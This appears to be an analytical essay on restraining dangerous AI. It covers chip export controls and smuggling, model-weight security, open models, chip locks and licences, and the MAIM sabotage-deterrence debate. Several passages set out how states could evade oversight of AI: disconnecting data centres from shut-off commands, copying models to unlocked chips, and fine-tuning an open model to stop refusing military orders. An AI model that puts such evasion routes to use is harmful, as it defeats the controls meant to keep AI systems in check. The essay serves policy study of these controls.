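Supporters of strikes reply that a delay is valuable even if the target tries again, because leaders die or lose elections, wars end, and a restarted programme might run out of money. Braut-Hegghammer responded in an opinion article by asking what the delay would be used for. She wrote that the choices after an attack on a nuclear programme are more strikes, containment or regime change. She argued that in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, air strikes achieved little, containment crumbled and regime change was a disaster.

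Her account of containment is too harsh. Political support for sanctions on Iraq had crumbled, but Saddam had no nuclear weapons programme when American troops invaded in 2003. Inspectors had dismantled his equipment in the 1990s, and he had not rebuilt it. Iraq gave the inspectors such free access only because it had lost a war, and few governments would allow as much without a similar defeat.

Delay is more clearly useful against a government that might become desperate, because it needs to last only as long as the crisis. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set limits meant to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, so that others would have time to respond if it broke the agreement. Iran expanded its enrichment after the United States left the agreement, and by the spring of 2025 American officials thought it could produce that much material in about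 a week.

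## Keeping dangerous AI out of reach: chips, model weights and know-how

To put an AI system in command of its army, the losing government needs a trained model, chips to run it on, and people who can set it up. Training its own model would take hundreds or thousands of times as many chips and much rarer skills. Other states could try to keep models, chips or expertise from it, as they try to keep enriched uranium from governments that want a bomb. Chips are the easiest to withhold because so few companies can make them.

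### The companies that make AI chips

AI chips are processors that very quickly do the simple calculations behind an AI model. Their supply depends on a few firms, which Scher and colleagues describe in the notes to their draft treaty. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need.

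AI chip production is a narrower bottleneck than any in nuclear technology. R. Scott Kemp found that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without help. By contrast, even China can't yet match Nvidia in AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that if the Chinese company Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, those chips would have about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei's output will be 1 to 2 percent of America's. Both figures come from arguments for restricting exports to China, but less partisan evidence also suggests a large gap. According to *AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee.

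A smaller country could not do better in the middle of a war, so it would need chips that somebody else had made.

### Export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By autumn 2026, exporters needed licences to send them to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or certain other countries. On 16 November, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the US Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

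The November rule also covers renting chips over the internet. Before it, a Chinese company could generally use banned chips remotely if they were in another country and belonged to a non-Chinese firm. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre that gives companies from restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

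Congress may soon add to this. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put three more measures into the annual defence bill. One would stop sales of Nvidia's newer chips to China for at least 18 months, another would extend limits on chipmaking machines, and the third would require a way to track exported chips.

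Chip export controls are meant to keep China behind the United States. China needs hundreds of thousands of chips to compete, so a control that stops most of them works. Enforcing a rule against handing command to untrusted AI would mean stopping much smaller shipments from reaching countries that may not be on any export-control list until they start losing a war. Many of these countries would need no more than 750 H100s.

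### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. Starting from exports, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Starting from sales in China, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about what reporters and police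 missed, and some of the same cases appear in both.

Trade records are a separate check on estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. It thinks restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts to roughly 1.5 million or more chips.

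It is hard to establish whether a particular company has smuggled chips. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. An Nvidia audit found only about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Politics also hinders enforcement. In November President Donald Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). American governments similarly put off acting against Pakistan's nuclear weapons program whenever they needed Pakistan's help.

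The smallest cases matter most for the losing government. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced chips to China through Southeast Asian traders, shell companies and purchases by universities. Over about half a year, investigators found only 56 chips bought by universities, worth $1.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is too few to change China's position in the AI race, but enough to run a very large model.

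### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling would be harder to hide if exporters could locate their chips after selling them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up.

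The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the chipmakers' trade association called the tracking requirements then before Congress untested and possibly unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas data centres to use its tracking software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

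Tracking would help most with diversions during shipping, because a missing reply would reveal them quickly. It would do little about a government that bought its chips legally and disconnected them from the internet when war came. Other states would learn that the chips had stopped responding, but tracking would not let them recover the chips, and the measure before Congress would not let anyone switch them off.

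### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has much stricter rules on chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and put it where inspectors could watch it. Members would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and would normally refuse to sell any to non-members.

The draft also limits the number of calculations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so training it would have been illegal.

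The limits on chips and training reinforce each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who hid one small cluster could therefore train a small model but would need years to train a banned one.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They expect inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a lower one would be harder to enforce, but they say it might have to fall to 8. A developer might also split a banned training run among many small clusters linked over the internet, which the draft tries to prevent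 by limiting memory and connection speed.

Running a finished model is much easier than training one, and the draft does less about it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so such a model would just fit on a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

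### Why model weights are hard to hold on to

Model weights are a file, and their biggest difference from nuclear material is that they can be copied without using up the original. Copying 1,000 gigabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, and the copy fits on a cheap disk. When China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, it had less left for itself, and Pakistan could use each kilogram in only one bomb. A government that gives its ally a model still has the model, and the ally can run as many copies as its chips allow.

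Companies that keep their weights secret have to protect every copy. In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each could withstand. The second level should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third should also stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth should stop ordinary operations by the leading intelligence services, and the fifth should stop their highest-priority ones. The team concluded that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take years and help from governments.

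A small country losing a war would probably fail to steal model weights from a company at the third security level. But a powerful ally's intelligence service might succeed and pass the weights on. The ally would risk the recipient leaking them or losing control of the system, but it wouldn't have to ship anything across a border.

A stolen or illegal model is also hard to get back. Barnett points out that companies make many copies of a model during ordinary training, on different chips and at different stages. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to other states. Inspectors in South Africa could weigh the uranium from the country's dismantled bombs and compare the total with the factory records. Nobody can do the equivalent with a file, since deleting one copy doesn't show whether others remain.

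American law does little to control model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration published export controls on the weights of some advanced models. The government never enforced them, and the November 2026 rule repealed them.

### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their weights, so nobody has to steal them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 operations to train. They accept that no treaty can stop people from using those already released. Their draft would restrict further large-scale training of such models, so that users could not easily make them much more capable. Users could still make small changes. For example, a government could train an open model to stop refusing military orders, which the owner of a closed model can prevent.

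In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A month later, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models. Both estimates are about a year old and may be out of date. Scores on standard tests may also overstate how well an open model would run an army.

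The open models are good enough to attract users. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that between February and September 2026, Chinese models went from a small minority to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use many companies' models. Price may explain this as much as quality. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Chinese developers are worried the American government will restrict their open models. A restriction might reduce the models' use in the United States, but it could not delete files that other governments have already downloaded.

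### Better methods need fewer chips

Know-how weakens the limits on chips every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates probably vary partly because studies measure ability differently, and a model can improve a great deal on one kind of test and only a little on another.

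The spread makes a large difference to planning. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. If efficiency improves threefold each year, someone could train an equally capable model within the limit after a little over four years. If it improves sixtyfold, they could do so in less than 14 months. The limit on clusters would also have to fall. To keep pace with threefold progress, Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year and below 1 after three, by which time inspectors would have to watch home computers.

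Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold on its own. Inspectors would have little warning of another such invention.

For this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and notice if any disappeared into a secret project. But a single researcher could publish a method, and the restriction would fail if AI systems learned to do the research themselves. Nuclear weapons design is a more encouraging precedent, since governments have kept many of its details secret for decades. However, that work began in military laboratories, whereas companies and universities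 have already published much of what they know about AI.

The losing government's engineers could run an open model with free software and published instructions, without inventing anything. Connecting the model to the drones and the supply system would be harder, but that work depends mostly on what the government's own officers know, which other states can't withhold.

| | What is scarce | Can it be copied? | What outsiders can see |
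|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium or plutonium | The material itself, which takes years to make | No | Reactors and large plants, but not always small centrifuge plants |
| AI chips | The ability to manufacture them | No | Large data centres, through their size and power use, but not small clusters |
| Secret model weights | Access to the file | Yes, in hours | Almost nothing |
| Open model weights | Nothing | Yes | Almost nothing |
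| Know-how | People who can improve on current methods | Yes, through publication and training | What researchers publish and where they work |

Of the three, chips are the most like nuclear material. They are easier to control in one way, because they go out of date within a few years and enriched uranium doesn't. If exporters stopped selling chips to a country, its stock would lose value. But many businesses have legitimate uses for AI chips and buy them in quantities that no uranium supplier would allow.

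### The Closing Window

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, published his paper on lost options in August 2026. He asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI later would still be able to. He lists 15 developments that could prevent it. Some concern chips, such as smuggling on a scale nobody can trace. Others weaken limits on training, produce a dangerous model that someone then has to contain, or make restraint politically impossible.

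He rates how hard each development would be to undo. He thinks governments could reverse four of them, including a refusal to accept inspections and an unwillingness to enforce the rules. Six would be difficult to reverse, among them the spread of chips into many hands and society's growing dependence on AI. The five he considers almost impossible to reverse are better training methods, new kinds of AI that need far fewer chips, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can copy itself and run without human help. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe.

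The ratings are Barnett's judgement rather than measurements, and he works for an organisation that already favours a ban. But most of them follow from the difference between objects and information. States can look for chips, but they can't make people forget a published method. He also admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies or how to recognise it, so the paper can't show how quickly the time to act is running out. He concludes that governments should act early. They could track chips, keep chip-making equipment in a few countries, and monitor what new models can do.

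Early action has drawbacks, though Barnett thinks they are relatively small. He would like small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. The owner of a data centre could then cut off a customer that was about to hand control of its army to an AI system. But a country that feared war would also see that it could be cut off, and might buy its own chips while it could. Barnett expects some states to stockpile chips if they see a ban coming, much as Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty while they were still at peace.

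Barnett also warns that a war between the United States and China could end the diplomacy that restraint depends on and push both sides to build more advanced AI. Great powers fighting each other would have little attention for keeping chips and model weights from a smaller country that was losing its own war.

### What the losing government could get today

The government could download an open model in an afternoon. It could run one copy on 16 H100s, which it might already own or could get from smugglers. A hundred copies would need about 1,600 chips, or roughly $50 million at 2025 prices, which many governments at war could afford. Scher and colleagues aren't sure inspectors would find clusters of about that size, especially if the government divided the chips among several buildings. Bombing might destroy some of the chips, but the model would survive on any intact disk that held a copy.

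The government would have more trouble with the best closed models. It could buy access to one through the internet, perhaps under another name, but the company could cut off that access as soon as it noticed what the customer was doing. To put such a model in command without that risk, the government would need the weights, which it would have to steal or get from an ally. Training an equivalent model would take at least 10,000 chips and months of work in a data centre that foreign intelligence services could probably see and an enemy could bomb.

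An open model may not be good enough to change the leaders' choice, because the enemy can download the same one and may also have a better one. Suppose the open model would give the government a 1 percent chance of victory and the best closed model 10 percent. With a baseline of 2 percent, the leaders would hand command to the closed model but not to the open one. Keeping the best systems secret could therefore be enough to prevent a handover, even though other states can do nothing about the open models. Secrecy would not stop leaders who expect to die if they obey, because they would accept even a 1 percent chance of victory.

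But the open model keeps improving. These leaders would use it if its chance of winning them the war passed 2 percent, which could happen before the war ended. The Iran-Iraq War lasted eight years, far longer than open models have taken to catch up with closed ones. Unless developers stopped publishing their best models, a government that held out long enough could download a model as good as the one it had failed to steal. To keep a still more dangerous system from such a government, other states would have to stop anyone from publishing it, and the surest way to do that is to prevent anyone from training it.

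## Restraining states that already have the capability

Preventing training does not restrain a state that has already finished it. The United States and China train most of the strongest AI systems, and neither depends on a foreign supplier that might refuse to provide models. Neither is likely to face occupation, but a defeat could still ruin their leaders, and either government might come to believe that losing the AI race means ruin. Their gamble would then have better odds than that of a small country with a downloaded model. If handing control to their own system gave them a 50 percent chance of escaping ruin, compared with 2 percent otherwise, safeguards would have to block the handover at least 96 percent of the time to deter them.

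Other states can try to agree with a government on locks for its system while that government is still secure and has little reason to hand command to a system it doesn't trust. If that fails, they can try to disable the system when it is about to take command.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In December 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found a lone American sentry with a rifle guarding allied aircraft on a runway, ready to take off with American nuclear bombs. By law only the president could release those bombs, but the sentry could hardly have stopped the pilots from taking off with them. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to allied forces.

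These locks, called permissive action links, block a weapon's arming circuits until someone enters the right code. A crew with the bomb but without the code can't set off a nuclear explosion. Later versions take longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. They also sit so deep in the mechanism that a thief would have to take the bomb apart and rebuild it to get around them.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. It would stop a rogue colonel but not an American president, who can order the codes released at any time. The lock restrains a government only if someone else holds the code, as the United States does for the bombs it keeps on allied bases.

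Ukraine was briefly in a similar position. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Some analysts thought Ukraine's engineers, who had built many of the Soviet missiles, could have got around the controls within a year or two. Their estimate was never tested, because Ukraine was at peace and had given up the warheads by 1996.

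People who expect to need a weapon in an emergency tend to dislike locks on it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch, though the Air Force has disputed this. Britain's submarine crews can fire their missiles without a code from London, because an attack might destroy the government before it could send one. After 2001, American officials considered sharing lock technology with Pakistan. Pakistani officers worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their bombs, and Pakistan developed its own.

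### Switches, licences and data centres abroad

An AI lock, like the American bombs in Europe, would need a code that a foreign government holds. Scher and colleagues describe three such arrangements in their notes on withdrawal from the treaty, but include none of them in the draft itself.

With mutual shut-off switches, American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's large chip clusters, and either government could permanently disable the other's chips. The switches work only if the command reaches the chips, so a government that had decided on a handover could first disconnect its data centres from the outside world. The switches could also start the fight they were meant to prevent. If both armies came to depend on AI, whichever side pressed first would cripple the other, so each would have a reason to press early in a crisis.

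Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, which would stop working unless several parties kept renewing its licence. A licence avoids the problem of delivering a command, and a government that cut the cable would only hurt itself. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the partners refuse to renew it as soon as they learn of a handover. The chips would run for another 15 days on average, long enough to fight a major battle. A one-day licence would shorten that to half a day, but then a technical fault or a quarrel over trade could quickly shut down every hospital and bank that used the chips.

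The number of approvals required also has a large effect on how often licences are wrongly refused or granted. Suppose three foreign governments issue the licences and decide independently. In an ordinary year, each has a 5 percent chance of refusing without good reason. In a real handover, each has a 20 percent chance of approving anyway, perhaps because it is an ally.

| Approvals needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that the chips keep running in a handover |
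|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 10% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 49% |

Only the strictest rule meets the 96 percent standard, and under it the state would face a wrongful shutdown about every seven years. A great power would be unlikely to accept that for its whole economy, though it might for a few very large clusters.

The last arrangement would move important data centres to other countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. This needs no new technology. But the host would have to be willing to defy the United States or China, and neither would want its military systems on foreign soil.

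The draft treaty includes one way to disable a state's chips. Article VII allows the treaty's technical body to use "remote deactivation capabilities" as one way of monitoring chips, if the Executive Council orders it. But the United States and China could each block the council's decisions, so the council could never switch off either country's chips against that country's wishes.

Partners also have to know when to use a lock, which is harder to judge for a finished model than for a training run. Some of the simpler restrictions that Scher and colleagues discuss would not help. Slow cables between chips, for instance, would prevent a cluster from training a large model but still let it run one, which is all a handover requires. The draft would also allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a handover of the army would probably happen.

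### Why a frightened state would remove the lock

A secure state could reasonably agree to mutual locks. Suppose it values its current position at 70 points and ruin at 0, and sees a 10 percent chance that a rival's untrusted AI will ruin it over the next decade. If locks on both sides cut that chance to 2 percent, they are worth 5.6 points. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the rival will abuse its power to shut off the state's chips, which would take away 40 points. That risk subtracts 2 points, leaving a net gain of 3.6. The locks would also give the state's leaders some protection from their own generals and from reckless successors.

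If relations worsen and the chance of abuse rises to 30 percent, the state loses 12 points by keeping the lock, more than the lock is worth. Its leaders would then want to remove it, even if they had no intention of putting an AI in command.

Governments already have this fear. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they could, and argued that building such features into chips would help hackers.

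Removing locks from thousands of chips would take time, and inspectors at the data centres might notice. Threats of punishment could still deter a state that started early. But the inspectors could not easily tell a government that feared abuse of the lock from one that was preparing a handover. If other states assumed a handover was coming and cut off the licences, they would confirm the fears of a government that was only worried about abuse.

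### How ready the technology is

Permissive action links have been in service for more than 60 years, but states do not yet have comparable locks for AI chips that they could rely on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that good security mechanisms on chips would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be ready in months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They think engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, because owners could probably bypass remote controls or refuse to update the chips' software.

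The estimate of two to five years is for locks that would withstand a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught tampering. The losing government does not care about being caught, so its engineers could attack the chips with full access and without hiding the damage. A lock that could survive this would take longer to develop, if it is possible at all.

A government can get around locks on its AI chips by copying the model to unlocked chips, and it needs only a small cluster of them. Nuclear locks don't have this weakness. Chip locks therefore have to cover almost every powerful chip in the country, including those made before the agreement. Even then they would probably only delay the government, though a delay might be enough if the war was nearly over.

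### The proposal to threaten sabotage

If a state has no locks, or has removed them, other states can still try to break its AI. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would do this to each other anyway. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

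Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could dominate every other state, while one that loses control endangers them all. Either way, its rivals see a threat to their survival and have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and go as far as attacking a data centre. Governments that expect this have less reason to try for AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the world was already approaching such a standoff. To make it safer, they proposed that governments make clear which projects would provoke sabotage, agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, build data centres away from cities, and eventually inspect one another's data centres.

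The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of retaliation, and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Sabotaging a project is denial of capability, and discouraging one through the threat of sabotage is deterrence by denial. Punishment plays only a small part, because a sabotaged state loses its project but keeps most of what it had before.

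### Whether the prospect of sabotage deters anyone

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well continue. David Abecassis of MIRI made a similar point.

Whether they are right depends on how much a state loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a state with a baseline of 70 has a 30 percent chance of building a system that would bring it to 100, and failure would lower it to 65. Without sabotage, trying is worth 30 + 0.7 × 65 = 75.5, so the state tries. If rivals can stop nine in ten such projects, the chance of success drops to 3 percent and trying is worth about 66, so the state gives up. But if failure left the state at 70, trying would be worth 70.9 even with the sabotage, slightly more than not trying.

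Hendrycks and Khoja reply that failure would be expensive, because protecting a project against sabotage takes time and money that a state could have spent on research. They add that sabotage is useful even against a state that will not be deterred, since it slows the project down and warns of worse to come. This is a good answer for states at peace, but it is less reassuring about leaders with a baseline of 2, who cannot lose 5 points.

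Sabotage would also be harder against these states. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is vulnerable because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. That is true of training, but a finished system can run in many smaller places, and a state with the strongest AI has plenty of data centres to choose from. Saboteurs might have more success attacking the networks that connect the system to the army, although militaries expect attacks on their communications and prepare for them.

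MAIM is therefore most useful before the system exists. Once a government is ready to hand over command to it, rivals would face many of the same problems as states taking Protective Actions under the MIRI draft.

### Why fear makes the threat believable

A country's threat to fight on another's behalf is often hard to believe because the country could stay out and survive. A state's threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence doesn't have this problem if the state expects to be ruined otherwise. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence whether or not the United States could control it.

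Suppose a state values its current position at 70 and would fall to 0 if its rival succeeded. Sabotage would stop the rival but has an even chance of starting a war, which would leave the state with 20. Sabotage is then worth 45. Waiting is worth more only if the rival's chance of success is below about 36 percent. The more a state fears subordination, the more its rival should believe its threat of sabotage.

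Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals or stealing their best models. They argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That seems right, but a government that publicly commits to sabotage may find it harder to back down when its evidence is poor.

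### What rivals can see

The evidence could well be poor. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies would watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are relatively easy to count, and could miss a better algorithm or design. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials partly because developing it took much less hardware than they expected. Many companies would be working on superintelligence at several sites each, and a breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence agency could report it. Governments would also hide their progress and spread false information about it. A spy inside a rival's laboratory could steal its methods as well as watch its progress, so the rival may treat the spying itself as hostile.

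Arnold worries that a government might miss a real bid for dominance, or might attack a rival that is only buying chips for an ordinary national cloud service. Suppose one in ten suspicious projects is a real bid, and intelligence agencies catch nine out of ten real bids but also raise false alarms over one in ten harmless projects. Out of 100 suspicious projects, they would raise nine correct alarms and nine false ones. Each alarm would then have a 50 percent chance of being correct, well above the 36 percent at which the frightened state prefers sabotage if a real bid would succeed. The state would attack after every alarm, and half of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

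Each side could also attack first because it expects the other to attack by mistake. Arnold thinks better monitoring could reduce these risks, and he treats MAIM as a useful starting point. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, and see it as a reason for the inspections they propose. But governments would have to agree to those inspections before the crisis, as they would with locks.

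### Where to draw the line

A threat also has to make clear what would trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by Abecassis, criticises the proposal's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that MAIM also lacks other conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including certainty of retaliation and confidence about who had attacked.

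Hendrycks and Khoja point to one line, intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. Abecassis objected that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that monitoring could support an earlier line if necessary. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without defining what would count, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

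Deterring attacks on the power grid is a weak comparison for deterring leaders in despair. The governments that might attack the grid have a great deal to lose and little to gain, so a vague warning is enough. A government that expects to be ruined soon has every reason to interpret the warning as permitting what it wants to do. Giving an existing AI system control of an army would also not cross the line that Hendrycks and Khoja draw, because nobody would be developing a new system.

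Abecassis co-wrote the MIRI draft, so he does not object to force in principle. The draft's limits on training runs and chip clusters don't cover a handover either, but inspectors could check compliance with them, and a threat of force to back them would be much easier to understand than a warning against seeking AI dominance.

### Keeping AI vulnerable or making it resilient

MAIM requires each side's projects to stay exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival that heavily protects its data centres and refuses inspections as confirming its hostile intentions. But a state might protect its data centres because it fears an attack, the same reason it might remove a lock.

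Two of the RAND critics have since turned to alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Mueller's Rideout strategy, written with David Frelinger, would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt. Mueller and Frelinger say they drew on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. One was the missile submarine, which made it less urgent to fire first because a government no longer feared losing all its weapons in a surprise attack.

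Making a government's AI more resilient to sabotage would make the government less likely to hand command to it hastily for fear of losing it. But resilience would also make the AI harder to stop if the government handed over command anyway. Which effect matters more depends on whether governments are more likely to hand over command because they fear sabotage or because they are losing a war unrelated to sabotage.

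### What a state might do after losing its AI

Leaders can still have other gambles after their AI system is sabotaged. Suppose leaders with a baseline of 2 have an AI system with a 10 percent chance of saving them, and also nuclear weapons. They think they have a 5 percent chance of forcing the enemy to stop if they threaten to use those weapons and carry out the threat if necessary. They would choose the AI, which is worth 10. If saboteurs destroy it, the nuclear gamble is still worth 5, more than the 2 they get by accepting defeat. The saboteurs would have stopped a handover but made nuclear war more likely. This danger is greatest with the two states most likely to have the strongest AI, since both have nuclear weapons.

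An offer of survival worth a little over 5 would remove the leaders' reason to gamble on nuclear weapons, so it should come with the sabotage or immediately after, before they turn to those weapons. A neutral state that carried out the sabotage would have to persuade the enemy to make the offer. If the enemy carried out the sabotage, its promise of restraint would come just after it had disabled the leaders' defences.
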